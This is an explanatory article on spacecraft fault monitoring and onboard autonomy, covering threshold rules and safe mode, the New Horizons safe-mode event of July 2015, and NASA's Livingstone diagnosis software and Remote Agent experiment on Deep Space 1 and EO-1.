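# Autonomous Fault Monitoring in Spacecraft and Deep-Space Missions: What the Cases Show About Trusting an Agent's Decisions

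## Why a spacecraft must judge its own faults

Autonomous fault monitoring is how a spacecraft detects that something aboard has gone wrong and responds without waiting for people on Earth. American engineers call it fault protection or fault management, and European agencies call it FDIR (fault detection, isolation and recovery). A fault is a defect or wrong state in a component, such as a stuck valve or a program that hangs, and it may or may not make the spacecraft lose a function. An anomaly is any behaviour that differs from what engineers expected, whether or not a fault caused it. On most missions, fault monitoring consists of limit checks with prepared responses. The last resort is safe mode, a minimal state in which the spacecraft secures power, temperature and radio contact, stops its other work and waits for instructions from Earth.

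Since 1999 engineers have also tried handing all or part of the job to agents, meaning software that has goals and chooses its own actions from what it observes. Remote Agent, which NASA flew on the probe Deep Space 1, is the earliest of the main cases, and by 2026 researchers were trying language models in the same role. Understanding the older method makes it easier to judge how far to trust an agent's choices, because an agent has to improve on that method and usually has to work alongside it.

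### Signal delay and the time a fault allows

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 km per second, so the one-way delay is the distance divided by that speed. At 96.5 million km from Earth, Deep Space 1 had a one-way delay of 322 seconds, or about 5.4 minutes. New Horizons, the NASA probe that flew past Pluto in July 2015, was 31.82 astronomical units away ten days before the flyby (Sky & Telescope, 2015). One unit is the mean distance from the Earth to the Sun, so New Horizons was 4.76 billion km away and a signal took 4.4 hours each way. NASA rounded this to 4.5 hours, and to nine for a question and its answer. Neither figure includes the time people need to read the telemetry (the measurements and status reports that a spacecraft sends home) and agree on a command.

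Often a spacecraft has no contact with Earth at all. A planet can pass between them (an occultation), or the Sun can block communication for days during solar conjunction. Missions also share large antennas, so contacts must be scheduled. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026) describes how the observatory's operators monitor telemetry during scheduled contacts and review it again after each pass. A fault can also cut the link, since a spacecraft that loses control of its orientation no longer points its antenna at Earth. The European standards body ECSS (2025) recommends that a deep-space craft be able to survive in safe mode, without any contact, for the longest solar conjunction of its mission plus ten days.

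None of this means that every fault needs a decision on board. What counts is how long the fault allows, and NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012), a draft that the agency had not formally approved, treats the matter as a race. The effects of a failure spread from part to part until one of them irrevocably compromises an objective of the mission. The handbook's name for the interval is "time to criticality". A response works only if

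sensor delay + transmission + processing + detection + decision + response < time to criticality.

When people on Earth decide how to handle a fault, the response time includes the signal's round trip and all their deliberation. The time available ranges from milliseconds to decades. A propellant leak during a long cruise may do no visible harm for months or years, but the deadline comes earlier, when too little propellant remains for the work at the destination. Many faults can wait for a decision from the ground, so the case for onboard authority has to be made fault by fault.

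### A rule, its threshold and its cost

Conventional fault protection runs on rules that engineers write before launch. In NASA's account, detection has three parts. A threshold separates acceptable readings from unacceptable ones, a filter checks that a bad reading is real, and a notice goes to the function that has to respond. The filter is usually a persistence count, or "three-strike" counter, which lets the rule fire only after several bad readings in a row. New Horizons launched with 126 such rules, each of which checked for data beyond a limit for a set period, according to *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007). When a rule fires, it runs a macro, a stored list of commands that can switch units on or off, change the spacecraft's mode, or enable and disable other rules.

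An invented example shows the trade-offs in setting a fault monitor's thresholds and delays. Suppose a battery normally supplies 28 volts and the main computer fails below 22. A short circuit in the payload (the scientific instruments) drains the battery by 0.02 volts per second, so the voltage will reach the computer's limit in 300 seconds. A monitor reads the voltage once a second. If five consecutive readings are below 25 volts, it switches off the payload, which takes 20 seconds. If the voltage has not recovered a minute later, it puts the spacecraft into safe mode.

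The voltage crosses 25 after 150 seconds, the fifth reading comes at about 155, and the payload is off at 175, 125 seconds before the computer would fail. If the short is somewhere else and turning off the payload doesn't help, the rule triggers safe mode at 235 seconds. If that takes another 20 seconds, it still finishes 45 seconds before the computer would fail. At the distance of Deep Space 1, the first sign of trouble would reach Earth 322 seconds after the short began, when the computer would already have stopped.

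Now suppose that a heater switches on twelve times a day and each time pulls the voltage down to 26.5 for eight seconds. This is normal and harmless. The choice of threshold then looks like this:

| Threshold | Crossed after | Payload off after | Margin before 300 s | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.0 V (tight) | 50 s | 75 s | 225 s | 12 |
| 25.0 V | 150 s | 175 s | 125 s | 0 |
| 22.4 V (loose) | 280 s | 305 s | none, 5 s too late | 0 |

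The tight rule would shut down the instruments every two hours because of false alarms, which are reports of a fault where there is none. The loose rule would raise no false alarms, but the spacecraft would be lost. The persistence count matters as much as the threshold. If the 27-volt rule required ten readings instead of five, the heater would no longer trigger it, and it would still finish after 80 seconds. However, an unforeseen, harmless voltage dip lasting more than ten seconds could still cause a false alarm.

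Requiring several consecutive bad readings also prevents false alarms from stray errors. If radiation corrupts one reading in 100,000 and the sensor is read once per second, a rule that triggers on a single reading gives a false alarm about every 28 hours. Five corrupted readings in a row will practically never occur if the errors are independent. When a sensor is stuck at a wrong value, its errors are not independent, so repeated readings don't help and a second sensor is needed. ECSS therefore forbids a monitor to trigger on one sample and requires either consecutive samples or redundant readings.

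A subtler weakness of thresholds is that each one suits the fault its designer imagined. NASA warns that engineers tend to treat a severe propellant leak as the worst case. A severe leak is easy to detect, but a small one may drain more propellant before a badly designed monitor responds.

### Escalation and safe mode

Spacecraft respond to faults in layers. ECSS requires fault functions to handle a failure at the lowest level that can, for example by retrying a command on a data bus, and to pass what they cannot handle to the next level up, with the ground as the highest level. *Euclid. III. The NISP Instrument* (2024) describes this pattern in the infrared instrument on Europe's Euclid telescope. The instrument's data processing units can either cut power to the detectors or leave them powered and only block commands to them, and its control unit passes the alarm on to the spacecraft. When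 a critical reading goes out of limits, Carruthers first turns toward the Sun in a slow roll, and it powers down its payload in safe mode only if that is not enough.

Below all this there is often a watchdog, a hardware timer that resets the computer unless software restarts the timer in time. On the spacecraft in *Learning in Orbit* (2026), the lowest-priority task must restart it at least every ten seconds. If a higher-priority task hangs and takes up the processor, the lowest-priority task can't run, and the watchdog resets the computer without having to identify the fault.

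NASA describes safe mode in the handbook as a change of goal, in which the spacecraft temporarily gives up its science and keeps only what it needs to stay alive and in touch. ECSS requires the spacecraft to reach a stable, safe condition from any starting state and to guarantee two-way radio contact. Almost nothing may interrupt the transition once it has begun, and people on the ground control the exit from safe mode. If a spacecraft cannot reach safe mode, ECSS provides a more basic survival mode.

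Spacecraft lose working time when they enter safe mode. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (2020) puts the loss at 4% of nominal operations, which is a lower bound because some anomalies interrupt a mission without triggering safe mode. The paper also estimates that onboard diagnosis and planning might reduce the effects of about half of these events, returning about a week of observing per telescope per year. The paper argues for autonomy, and this gain is a projection. But it does show that an agent could offer mostly additional time and data, since well-tuned rules already do a fair job of preventing the loss of spacecraft.

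### New Horizons, July 2015

On 4 July 2015, New Horizons was ten days from Pluto after more than nine years of flight. The operations centre at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory lost the spacecraft's signal at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to NASA's mission update, reproduced in full in The Planetary Society's *New Horizons enters safe mode 10 days before Pluto flyby*. In between, NASA reported, the onboard autopilot had detected a problem, switched from the main computer to the backup, put the spacecraft in safe mode and ordered the backup to contact Earth.

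The cause came out within two days. Project manager Glen Fountain explained it at a briefing, which Lakdawalla (2015) reported in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*. Engineers were loading the long command sequence for the flyby, and the processor could not handle writing it to flash memory while also compressing earlier science data to make room. All the hardware was healthy, and the conflict came from the timing of commands that people had written. NASA cites failure databases in which human error accounts for some 80 to 90% of system failures, and warns designers against preparing only for parts that break at random.

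Because of the delay, the signal that stopped on Earth at 1:54 p.m. had stopped at the spacecraft at about 9:30 that morning. The new signal that arrived at 3:15 had left the backup computer at about 10:50, three hours before anyone on Earth knew of a problem. If the spacecraft had waited for instructions, the earliest possible command would have reached it at about 6:20 in the evening, almost nine hours after the overload. The controllers knew from the design that the backup would need about an hour to begin transmitting. They looked for its signal and found it when they expected to.

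People then took over. A review board met at 4 p.m., and engineers read the telemetry, found the conflict and planned a recovery. By 6 July the main computer was running again, the flyby commands were aboard, and NASA (2015) announced that science would resume at 12:34 p.m. the next day. The mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach. Much of that loss was deliberate. Alan Stern, the principal investigator, told the briefing that he had chosen to give up those days' science so the team could concentrate on preparing for the flyby.

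The same overload during the flyby would have had a different result, because the spacecraft would have been in encounter mode, in which it does not enter safe mode. Instead, the processor restarts and rejoins the timeline, which takes about seven minutes. The planners had scheduled each highest-priority observation twice, at least seven minutes apart, so that one restart could not spoil both. Engineers call entering safe mode a fail-safe response and restarting to continue the timeline a fail-operational one. Stopping to wait nine hours for advice made sense on 4 July, but on 14 July it would have defeated the purpose of the mission. People had worked out both responses beforehand, so the software only had to select one according to the spacecraft's current mode.

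### Automation, autonomy and choice

New Horizons got through 4 July without software that could properly be called an agent, because it did not have to diagnose its own fault. Handling a fault involves detection, which is deciding that something is wrong; diagnosis, which is locating and identifying the cause; and recovery, which is restoring the lost function or settling for a lesser goal. The software detected a problem and responded to it, and engineers on Earth diagnosed it later. NASA notes that this is common, because a safe state protects the spacecraft whatever the cause.

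A spacecraft needs to diagnose a fault when the remedy depends on the cause. In the battery example, the low voltage could come from a short in the payload, a dying battery cell or solar panels turned away from the Sun, and a single voltage reading is not enough to distinguish them. Engineers call such a set of possible causes an ambiguity group. Switching off the payload would fix the short, but it would only give the spacecraft more time if a cell were dying, and it would not turn the panels back toward the Sun. Software that has to repair the spacecraft and continue the mission must therefore narrow the group down. Livingstone, the diagnosis program that flew on Deep Space 1, did this by reasoning from a model of the spacecraft. Diagnosis also adds a new way to fail, because a wrong diagnosis can lead the software to repair the wrong part.

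Fixed rules and agents differ in when and where the response to a diagnosed fault is decided. According to NASA, this decision involves working out which functions the failure threatens, identifying the possible responses and their likely outcomes, and selecting one. With a fixed rule, engineers do all of this years in advance, and the onboard software only matches an event to the stored answer. An agent does it aboard the spacecraft when the fault occurs, using what it can observe. It can therefore respond to a combination of circumstances for which nobody wrote a rule, but nobody has reviewed its answer in advance.

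The words "automation" and "autonomy" often blur this difference. In the handbook, automation means that a machine does a job instead of a person, and autonomy concerns where control sits. The more a spacecraft decides aboard, the more autonomous it is from the ground. New Horizons was both automated and autonomous on 4 July, but it made no choice in the sense above. Press releases about "autonomous" spacecraft seldom make clear which of these they mean.

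ECSS grades autonomy on a scale of four levels:

| Level | What the spacecraft does aboard |
|---|---|
| E1 | Follows real-time control from the ground, with a limited onboard capability for safety |
| E2 | Carries out operations that the ground planned in advance, from a stored schedule |
| E3 | Adapts its operations to events and runs onboard control procedures |
| E4 | Pursues goals and replans the mission to reach them |

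An agent with a planner belongs at E4 on the ECSS scale, but that scale applies to normal mission execution. ECSS has no comparable scale for faults and sets restrictions instead. A fault response must leave the spacecraft in a deterministic configuration. The spacecraft must report what it did and the data that triggered the response. Ground controllers must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off, and in normal modes a function they have disabled stays disabled until they enable it again.

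The demand for a deterministic outcome is the difficult one for agents. It does not rule them out, because engineers can build a planner that always gives the same answer from the same starting state. But while an engineer can list every configuration that a response may produce under 126 rules, the list for a planner may be too long to write or read, so some other form of evidence has to replace it.

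### What to ask of any such system

NASA's handbook is mainly about how to build fault management, and much of its advice comes from missions that got it wrong. It recommends designing for failures in parallel with normal behaviour, starting from both the functions the mission cannot do without and a list of parts that might break. No such list is complete, so some protections have to cover failures whose causes nobody predicted. The handbook also states that fault management should always make the system safer. Each added monitor and response can itself go wrong, though, and onboard fault logic played a part in the losses of the telescope Hitomi, the lander HAKUTO-R and the orbiter Lunar Trailblazer.

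Designers often leave fault management until late. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) describes an attempt to start sooner on HelioSwarm, a planned group of spacecraft that will study the solar wind. The engineers built fault models early and used early design data to generate their failure mode analysis and fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes). NASA regards fault management added at the end as a bandage. Starting early matters even more for an agent that reasons from a model, because the agent can be no better than the model.

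Four questions are worth asking about every system that takes over this work: what the software may decide, how its builders tested it, who can stop it and how quickly, and what happened when it ran. Choosing when to photograph a volcano and choosing which computer to switch off carry very different risks. After NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993, investigators found that nobody had run its fault protection software on the flight spacecraft before launch. A disable command is a real safeguard in Earth orbit but a weak one at Pluto, where it arrives more than four hours after someone sends it. Some of these systems encountered real faults in flight, others encountered only faults that engineers had staged, and several have run only in simulation.

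## Livingstone: diagnosing faults from a model of the spacecraft

Livingstone is a diagnosis program that NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the mid-1990s to work out which part of a spacecraft has failed and to find a command that restores the lost function. It flew on Deep Space 1 in 1999 as part of Remote Agent. A rewritten version, Livingstone 2, ran on the satellite Earth Observing One (EO-1) in 2004 and 2005.

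Livingstone's engineers described how each component behaves when it works and when it is broken, and a general search program used that description to find the combination of working and broken parts that fit the readings. This approach, called model-based diagnosis, differs from conventional fault protection, which pairs a symptom with a response. Engineers can reuse the search program on another spacecraft by changing only the description.

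Williams and Nayak (1996) formalized the method in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*. They argued that over years in space a probe can meet far more failure scenarios than engineers could list before launch. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998), in *The New Millennium Remote Agent*, conceded that a hardwired response to any single fault is plausible. They were concerned about combinations of faults, whose number grows exponentially the longer a spacecraft has to run unattended.

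### What the model contains

The model is a set of components and the connections between them. Each component has a few modes, some healthy and some faulty. In an example from Muscettola and colleagues, a valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. Each mode constrains the quantities around it. When a valve is closed, for instance, its inflow and outflow are both zero. The same is true when it is stuck closed, so the two modes look alike until the software commands the valve to open.

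These quantities take only a few values. Software modules called monitors sort each raw reading into a category, such as "zero", "low" or "nominal", before Livingstone receives it. Pressures of 18.7 and 19.2 bar may both arrive as "nominal".

Components change mode through transitions. A nominal transition usually follows a command, such as one telling an open valve to close. A failure transition can happen at any step, and the modellers assign it a rough probability. Some failures are repairable. For example, the valve driver, an electronic unit that passes commands to the valve, can enter a "resettable" mode from which a reset command restores it. Nominal transitions also have penalties, so that the program chooses a reset over switching the driver off and on again.

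The connections let Livingstone distinguish a broken part from a healthy part that depends on it. The valve receives its commands only through the driver, so if the driver is dead, the model predicts that the valve will stay where it is. A valve that fails to move may therefore not be broken.

Williams and Nayak define such a system as a triple (Π, Σ, T). Π is a finite set of variables, each with a finite number of possible values. Σ is the set of states that satisfy all the constraints, and T is the set of transitions, each of which maps a state to the set of states that may follow it. At every step, each component makes exactly one transition, either its nominal one or a failure. The model represents two simultaneous faults as two components making failure transitions in the same step.

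Two deliberate restrictions keep the reasoning fast. Each variable can take only a finite number of values, so the model reduces to propositional logic, in which each statement is true or false and simple procedures can draw the consequences. The program also reasons one step at a time, from the present state to the next.

### From a command to a repair

Livingstone receives the monitors' readings and a copy of each command that Remote Agent's executive sends to the hardware (Dorais, Kurien and Rajan, *Remote Agent Demonstration*). It uses the last inferred state and the new command to predict the components' modes and the expected sensor readings. If the actual readings match the prediction, it reports the new state to the executive. If they don't, at least one component has not made its nominal transition, and Livingstone has to identify which.

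In the formal account, the states that remain possible after a step are

S(i+1) = [ τ₁(S(i), μ(i)) ∪ τ₂(S(i), μ(i)) ∪ … ] ∩ O(i+1)

where S(i) is the set of states possible before the step, μ(i) is the command, each τ is one combined transition of all the components, and O(i+1) is the set of states that match the new readings. The program considers everything that could have happened and discards whatever the sensors contradict.

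To rank the explanations that survive, Williams and Nayak use Bayes' rule:

p(τ | O) ∝ p(O | τ) × p(τ)

A transition that contradicts the readings has p(O | τ) = 0 and is ruled out. If a transition makes exactly these readings certain, p(O | τ) = 1 and only the prior p(τ) matters. Williams and Nayak acknowledge that p(O | τ) is difficult to estimate when a faulty mode allows the readings without making them certain, and that this needs more research. The problem affects any fault whose symptoms the modellers cannot specify precisely.

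Checking every combination of modes is out of the question. The spacecraft model in the 1996 tests had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 10⁴³ combinations. Livingstone avoids nearly all of them through conflict-directed best-first search, which runs as follows:

1. Start with the most probable candidate, in which every component made its nominal transition.
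2. Check the candidate against the constraints and the readings. If it is consistent, keep it as a diagnosis and queue the less probable candidates next to it.
3. If it is inconsistent, extract a conflict, which is a set of assumptions that cannot all be true together.
4. Generate new candidates by changing one component at a time, discard those that still contain the conflict, and queue the rest in order of probability.
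5. Take the best candidate from the queue and return to step 2, until there are enough diagnoses.

A single conflict rules out every candidate diagnosis that contains it. For example, if a reading of no flow contradicts the assumption that the driver and the valve are both working, a fault in the radio or the star tracker alone cannot explain the reading, so the search skips those candidates.

The first evidence that this was fast enough came from Newmaap, a simulated, scaled-down version of the Saturn probe Cassini that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory devised as a trial. Across seven failure scenarios, Livingstone checked 4 to 16 candidates per diagnosis and took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time. It was left with two possible explanations in six scenarios and three in the seventh, because the simulated craft had too few sensors to narrow them to one. Real spacecraft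 have the same problem, since every sensor adds weight.

Recovery uses the same search to choose a command. The executive supplies a goal, such as "produce thrust", and the program looks for the command with the lowest penalty that reaches the goal in the next state, whichever of the possible present states is the true one. Cassini's propulsion system shows why the penalty matters. It had two main engines, which received propellant through latch valves that can open and close repeatedly and pyro valves that can change state only once. If the left engine fails, the spacecraft can switch to the right one by firing two pyro valves and opening the remaining latch valves. Firing more pyro valves might also work, but it would leave fewer options for later. In the Newmaap scenarios, this search took another 1.6 to 6.1 seconds. Because the search covers only one step, the 1996 formulation does not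 look for repairs that must pass through an intermediate state.

### A camera that will not switch off

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows the whole method. A camera has a power switch and a current sensor, and it sends a status message over a data link every second while it has power. The executive commands the camera to turn off. The model predicts that the switch will open and the sensor will read "off", but the sensor still reads "on".

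The conflict consists of two assumptions, that the switch responded to its command and that the sensor works. At least one of them is false. If the switch sticks with a probability of 0.001 and the sensor freezes at its last reading with a probability of 0.0001, the stuck switch is ten times as likely, because both faults fully explain the reading and only their prior probabilities differ.

Then the status messages stop. A camera with power and a healthy link would still be sending them, so a stuck switch can explain the silence only if the link has failed too. Give the link a failure probability of 0.001 as well, and treat the faults as independent:

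| Explanation | Prior probability | Share after the current reading | Share after the messages stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch stuck on | 0.001 | 91% | impossible |
| Sensor frozen | 0.0001 | 9% | 99% |
| Switch stuck on and link failed | 0.000001 | 0.1% | 1% |

The other combinations never reach more than about 0.1%. The frozen sensor was at first a tenth as likely as the rival explanation and is now a hundred times as likely. Lecture notes by Nayak turn these products into sums by giving each fault a cost, the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than the component's most probable mode. In base 10, the switch and the link cost 3 each and the sensor costs 4. The rival explanation initially has the lower total, 3 against the sensor's 4, but its total rises to 6 after the second observation.

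A stuck switch would require cutting the supply line further upstream, which might also disable a heater on the same line, whereas a frozen sensor should just be ignored. Software that acted on the first reading would have cut the line because of a diagnosis that was 91% likely but wrong, and waiting one more second would have prevented the mistake.

Software can also issue commands to gather evidence about a fault. It might command the camera to take a picture, since only a camera with power can respond. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* treats this as a planning problem, in which the software chooses a sequence of actions that will distinguish between the remaining candidate diagnoses.

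The 2019 paper starts with the shortage of sensors seen in the Newmaap trial. Engineers choose measurements for controlling a spacecraft, and these may not be enough to isolate its faults.

### Keeping more than one history

The version of Livingstone on Deep Space 1 kept a single hypothesis, according to NASA Tech Briefs (2007), although the 1996 account allows for several. In the camera example, it would have recorded the switch as stuck on and discarded the possibility that the sensor had frozen. When the messages stopped, it could only have added to that explanation, and with the switch assumed to be stuck on, only a failed link could account for the silence. It would then have reported faults in the switch and the link, which were both healthy, and missed the frozen sensor.

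The risk grows when a fault stays hidden for several steps. The tutorial slides *Trajectory Representation* give the example of a pumping system. The software turns on the electronics, commands the valves and starts the pump before a reading shows that nothing flows. The valve driver may have failed at the first step, which would have kept the valves from opening. No reading showed this at the time, so a program that tracks only one history would have recorded a working driver and open valves. It would then have to attribute the lack of flow to something that happened later.

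An obvious remedy is to keep the most likely complete histories and extend them all, but according to *Trajectory Representation*, the memory needed grows in proportion to time and the number of histories to search grows exponentially. Kurien and Nayak (2000), in *Back to the Future for Consistency-Based Trajectory Tracking*, worked out the compromise behind Livingstone 2. Their algorithm summarises stretches of the likely histories. It works with a partial set of states for as long as they are consistent with the readings, and reconsiders its earlier assumptions when the readings rule those states out. In the camera example, it could keep both explanations after the first reading and discard the stuck-switch explanation after the second.

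### The flight on EO-1

EO-1, a working Earth observation satellite in orbit since November 2000, already carried the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, an agent that planned and commanded its observations. In September 2004 engineers loaded Livingstone 2 alongside the agent on the data recorder's processor, which ran at about eight million instructions per second. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, describes the set-up and the first tests.

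The program monitored the recorder and two imaging instruments, Hyperion and the Advanced Land Imager. The Hyperion model had only three components: the aperture cover, the sensor for the cover's position, and the electronics. The electronics had three normal modes (idle, standby and imaging) and two faulty ones ("error" and a catch-all "unknown fault").

Telemetry lags behind commands, so a reading taken before a command can look like a fault after it. The engineers therefore put a transient mode between each pair of steady modes. While the cover is "opening", the model allows any reading. Once a timer runs out, the constraints of "open" apply. Livingstone keeps diagnosing the other components while the timer runs.

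The engineers simulated each fault by changing as few telemetry values as they needed to during a normal imaging sequence. Of the 17 test scenarios, two had no faults and 15 each tested one fault mode. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report success in 16 of the 17 in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*. Ground tests had already exposed the weak spot. The software enabled a data gate and then disabled it before the telemetry for "enabled" had arrived, so a gate that had failed to respond looked the same as one that had worked.

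One scenario was the camera problem on a real instrument, the Land Imager. After the command to disable power to its mechanism, the power still read "enabled". Livingstone 2 reported that either the power component or its sensor had failed. No later reading could distinguish the two, so both remained candidates at the end of the scenario.

In another scenario, the sensor that shows whether the cover is fully open had failed. The program first listed two possible faults, a failed sensor and a cover stuck halfway. Later the software commanded the cover to close, and a separate sensor confirmed that it had. A stuck cover could not have closed, so only the sensor fault remained. The Deep Space 1 version could not make this kind of revision.

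For the initial checkout, a diagnosis counted as correct if the candidates included the injected fault and all the others were possible. That is a fair standard for a report to an engineer, but a program with authority to make repairs would still have to choose among the candidates. The slow processor also limited the number of candidates. In one scenario, the search on board stopped before it had found all the possibilities, so the flight software and the ground version returned different double faults that were equally likely.

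Diagnosis was also slow because the processor could not keep up with the sensors. They delivered readings every one to four seconds, but Livingstone 2 waited between 8 and 40 seconds for telemetry to arrive. That delay is acceptable for a slowly draining battery but too long for a fault that becomes critical within milliseconds.

Livingstone 2 could only send its candidate diagnoses to the ground, without recommending a repair or indicating how serious the fault was. An alert normally stayed on until the program shut down, even if someone had fixed the problem. EO-1 had little spare hardware for demonstrating a recovery anyway.

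The long runs that followed the staged faults totaled at least 143 days in orbit, with about 15 imaging events a day. No real fault occurred in the components the model covered. Timing problems caused two episodes of false alarms. In the first, a radio downlink overlapped with imaging, and Livingstone 2 received the resulting telemetry but not the downlink commands. In the second, the processor was so busy that the report of a motor's power coming on arrived 0.3 seconds before the command that had caused it, so the diagnosis was wrong even though it followed correctly from the inputs.

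Hayden and colleagues contradict themselves about the longest run, which lasted 55 days. They say in their conclusion that it had no false alarms, but their table of results puts the second episode at the end of that run. The log entries support the table because their timestamps, read as ordinary Unix time, fall on 4 September 2005, 55 days after the run began.

With only two episodes in roughly 2,100 imaging events, the software showed that it could run for months without raising many false alarms, but how well it would have caught a real fault is unknown.

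### Faults outside the model

EO-1's regular fault protection consisted mostly of limit checks on single telemetry values. Hayden and colleagues compare these checks with Livingstone 2 and find that a failure in a shared part, such as a power supply, can trip many checks at once without any of them identifying the cause. Livingstone 2 could trace the symptoms to the supply. In one test, an aperture cover failed to move because it had lost power, and the program identified the power supply as the cause and ruled out the cover. It could also attribute symptoms to a faulty sensor, which the limit checks could not do.

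The limit checks had practical advantages, though. Engineers could write and inspect each one separately, and operators could switch off a single check when it interfered with an operation. For example, one check guarded against pointing the instruments at the Sun with their covers open. Operators disabled it for a manoeuvre in the Earth's shadow and re-enabled it afterwards.

Spacecraft engineers most wanted to know how they could be sure an agent would work as advertised. Muscettola and colleagues answered that engineers could read the model. An engineer who knows how a valve works can check its modes and constraints in the model without understanding the search algorithm. Other researchers later used formal methods to check Livingstone models. Livingstone could also produce the chain of inferences behind a diagnosis, but the EO-1 team left this feature out of the flight software, partly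 because the explanations would have taken up scarce telemetry. Operators therefore received only the candidate diagnoses and their ranks.

A readable model can still be incomplete, and Livingstone can identify only the faults its model can express. The "unknown fault" mode helps somewhat, because it lets the program flag a component without identifying what is wrong with it. It doesn't help if the cause is an interaction that nobody modelled, such as a short circuit between two units that the model treats as separate. Livingstone 2 also could not represent one fault causing another, such as a failed regulator letting through a surge that breaks a valve downstream. It could not work out the satellite's state at startup either, so the operators had to start it while the instruments were idle to avoid false alarms.

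Slow drift poses a different problem. Suppose a monitor reports any tank pressure between 17 and 21 bar as "nominal", and the tank, now at 19, loses 0.01 bar a day. For 200 days Livingstone would receive the same value and detect no fault. The older method, a simple limit check at 17 bar, would be just as late, but Livingstone's model can't help diagnose the fault until the reported category changes. Cobb, Yager and Jacobus (1999), in *Anytime Diagnosis Using Model-Based Methods for Satellite Diagnostics*, observe that many satellite anomalies develop this way and go unnoticed until they are critical. A monitor that computes the trend and reports "falling" would solve the problem, but then the monitor would detect the fault and the model would only interpret it.

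Elisha Sacks and Jon Doyle, two critics of modelling with such coarse, qualitative values, had called its equations "far too general for practical use". Muscettola and colleagues replied that their experience with Livingstone on Deep Space 1 had been the opposite. Simple deviations from normal were enough for diagnosis, and nobody had to tune numerical parameters. If the designers chose a stronger thruster valve, the model stayed the same, because "nominal thrust" stood for a new number. The coarse values also made the fast logic possible.

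This reply is convincing for abrupt faults in parts with a few distinct states, but it does not extend to parts that behave continuously. The EO-1 team left attitude control, power and Hyperion's cooler out of the model for this reason. Safe mode exists largely to protect power and attitude, so the flight did not test the method where a wrong diagnosis would have mattered most. Ames was already working on a successor, the Hybrid Diagnostic Engine, whose requirements included addressing these weaknesses.

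### Why missions did not adopt it

Kurien and Moreno (2010), in *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, reported that no spacecraft project had adopted Livingstone for operations or flown it again, and that they knew of none that had adopted any other form of model-based diagnosis. James Kurien helped write Livingstone 2, so an outsider's bias is unlikely to explain this assessment.

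One obstacle was the work of building the model. In *Automatic Systems Diagnosis Without Behavioral Models*, Gupta, Abreu and colleagues cite feedback from industry that the labour and expertise modelling requires can outweigh the benefits of the diagnosis. Johan de Kleer, one of the founders of the field, co-wrote the paper. The EO-1 team had the same difficulty on a small scale. When the agent began to control seven new activities, the engineers wanted to extend the model but lacked the resources to build and test a larger one, so they made minimal changes.

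The benefit was also smaller than the developers had expected. Kurien and Moreno propose estimating the most that a perfect diagnosis and recovery system could have added to a mission that has already flown, then considering everything that has to happen before a real system delivers any of that value. By applying this method to the Mars Exploration Rovers, they found specific wrong assumptions behind their earlier hopes.

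Onboard diagnosis can save part of a mission only if a fault occurs in a component that the model covers, the ground is too slow to deal with it, and the spacecraft has another way to do the job. No such fault occurred on EO-1 in 143 days, and the satellite had few spare parts to switch to if one had occurred.

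## Remote Agent: handing command of Deep Space 1 to software

Remote Agent controlled part of Deep Space 1 for about 35 hours in May 1999, two months before the probe's encounter with an asteroid. It planned the spacecraft's activities, issued the commands and responded to faults. It included the original Livingstone and could act on its diagnoses, whereas Livingstone 2, on EO-1 five years later, could only send its diagnoses to the ground.

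The idea grew out of Cassini, which had to brake into orbit around Saturn without help from Earth. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* (Pell, Sawyer and colleagues) describes how Cassini's designers prepared a command sequence for that manoeuvre. If the main engine shut down, the software would switch to the spare, work out how much braking remained and restart the same sequence. Cassini could not write a new sequence for itself, so any other situation would have needed its own special design.

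In autumn 1995, a prototype of Remote Agent did its own planning in a simulation of Cassini's arrival at Saturn, and NASA chose it for Deep Space 1, a mission to test 12 new technologies. It was originally meant to be part of the main flight software, but in March 1997 the project adopted Mars Pathfinder's software instead and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) puts the total cost at $8 million, including $3 million for the experiment phase.

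### From goals to commands

Remote Agent had four parts: a mission manager, a planner, an executive and Livingstone. The mission manager kept a list of goals that operators could edit from the ground. For the flight, the list had only two goals, which were to spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The mission manager selected the goals for the next stretch of time and passed them to the planner, along with the executive's projection of the spacecraft's state at the start of the plan.

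The planner then worked out the activities that the goals required. To determine its orbit, the spacecraft had to photograph asteroids whose positions were known. The planner queried the navigation software for which asteroids to photograph and the attitude control software for how long each turn would take. It laid out the plan on parallel timelines, such as one for the camera and one for the spacecraft's orientation. Each timeline was a sequence of tokens, each representing an activity or a state that lasted for some time.

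Rules in the planner's model connected the tokens. The rule for thrusting, for example, required 2,416 watts of power, an engine in standby immediately before and after, and a constant pointing direction throughout. If a goal called for thrust, the planner had to add the standby periods, the pointing and any turn needed to reach that direction. It kept adding tokens until the plan satisfied every rule. When it got stuck, it undid its most recent choice and tried another, a method called chronological backtracking. If the bad choice came early, the planner can waste a lot of time trying useless variations of later choices first, which engineers call thrashing.

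Each plan for the experiment had 90 to 134 constraints and 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan, using about a quarter of a 20 MHz processor.

The executive ran the timelines in parallel, each in its own program thread, and broke each activity down into commands. The plan gave ranges for start and end times, so a small delay did not ruin it. While an activity depended on a condition, such as the camera being on, the executive locked that condition. If Livingstone or a monitor reported that the condition no longer held, the executive interrupted the activities that depended on it and tried to restore the condition.

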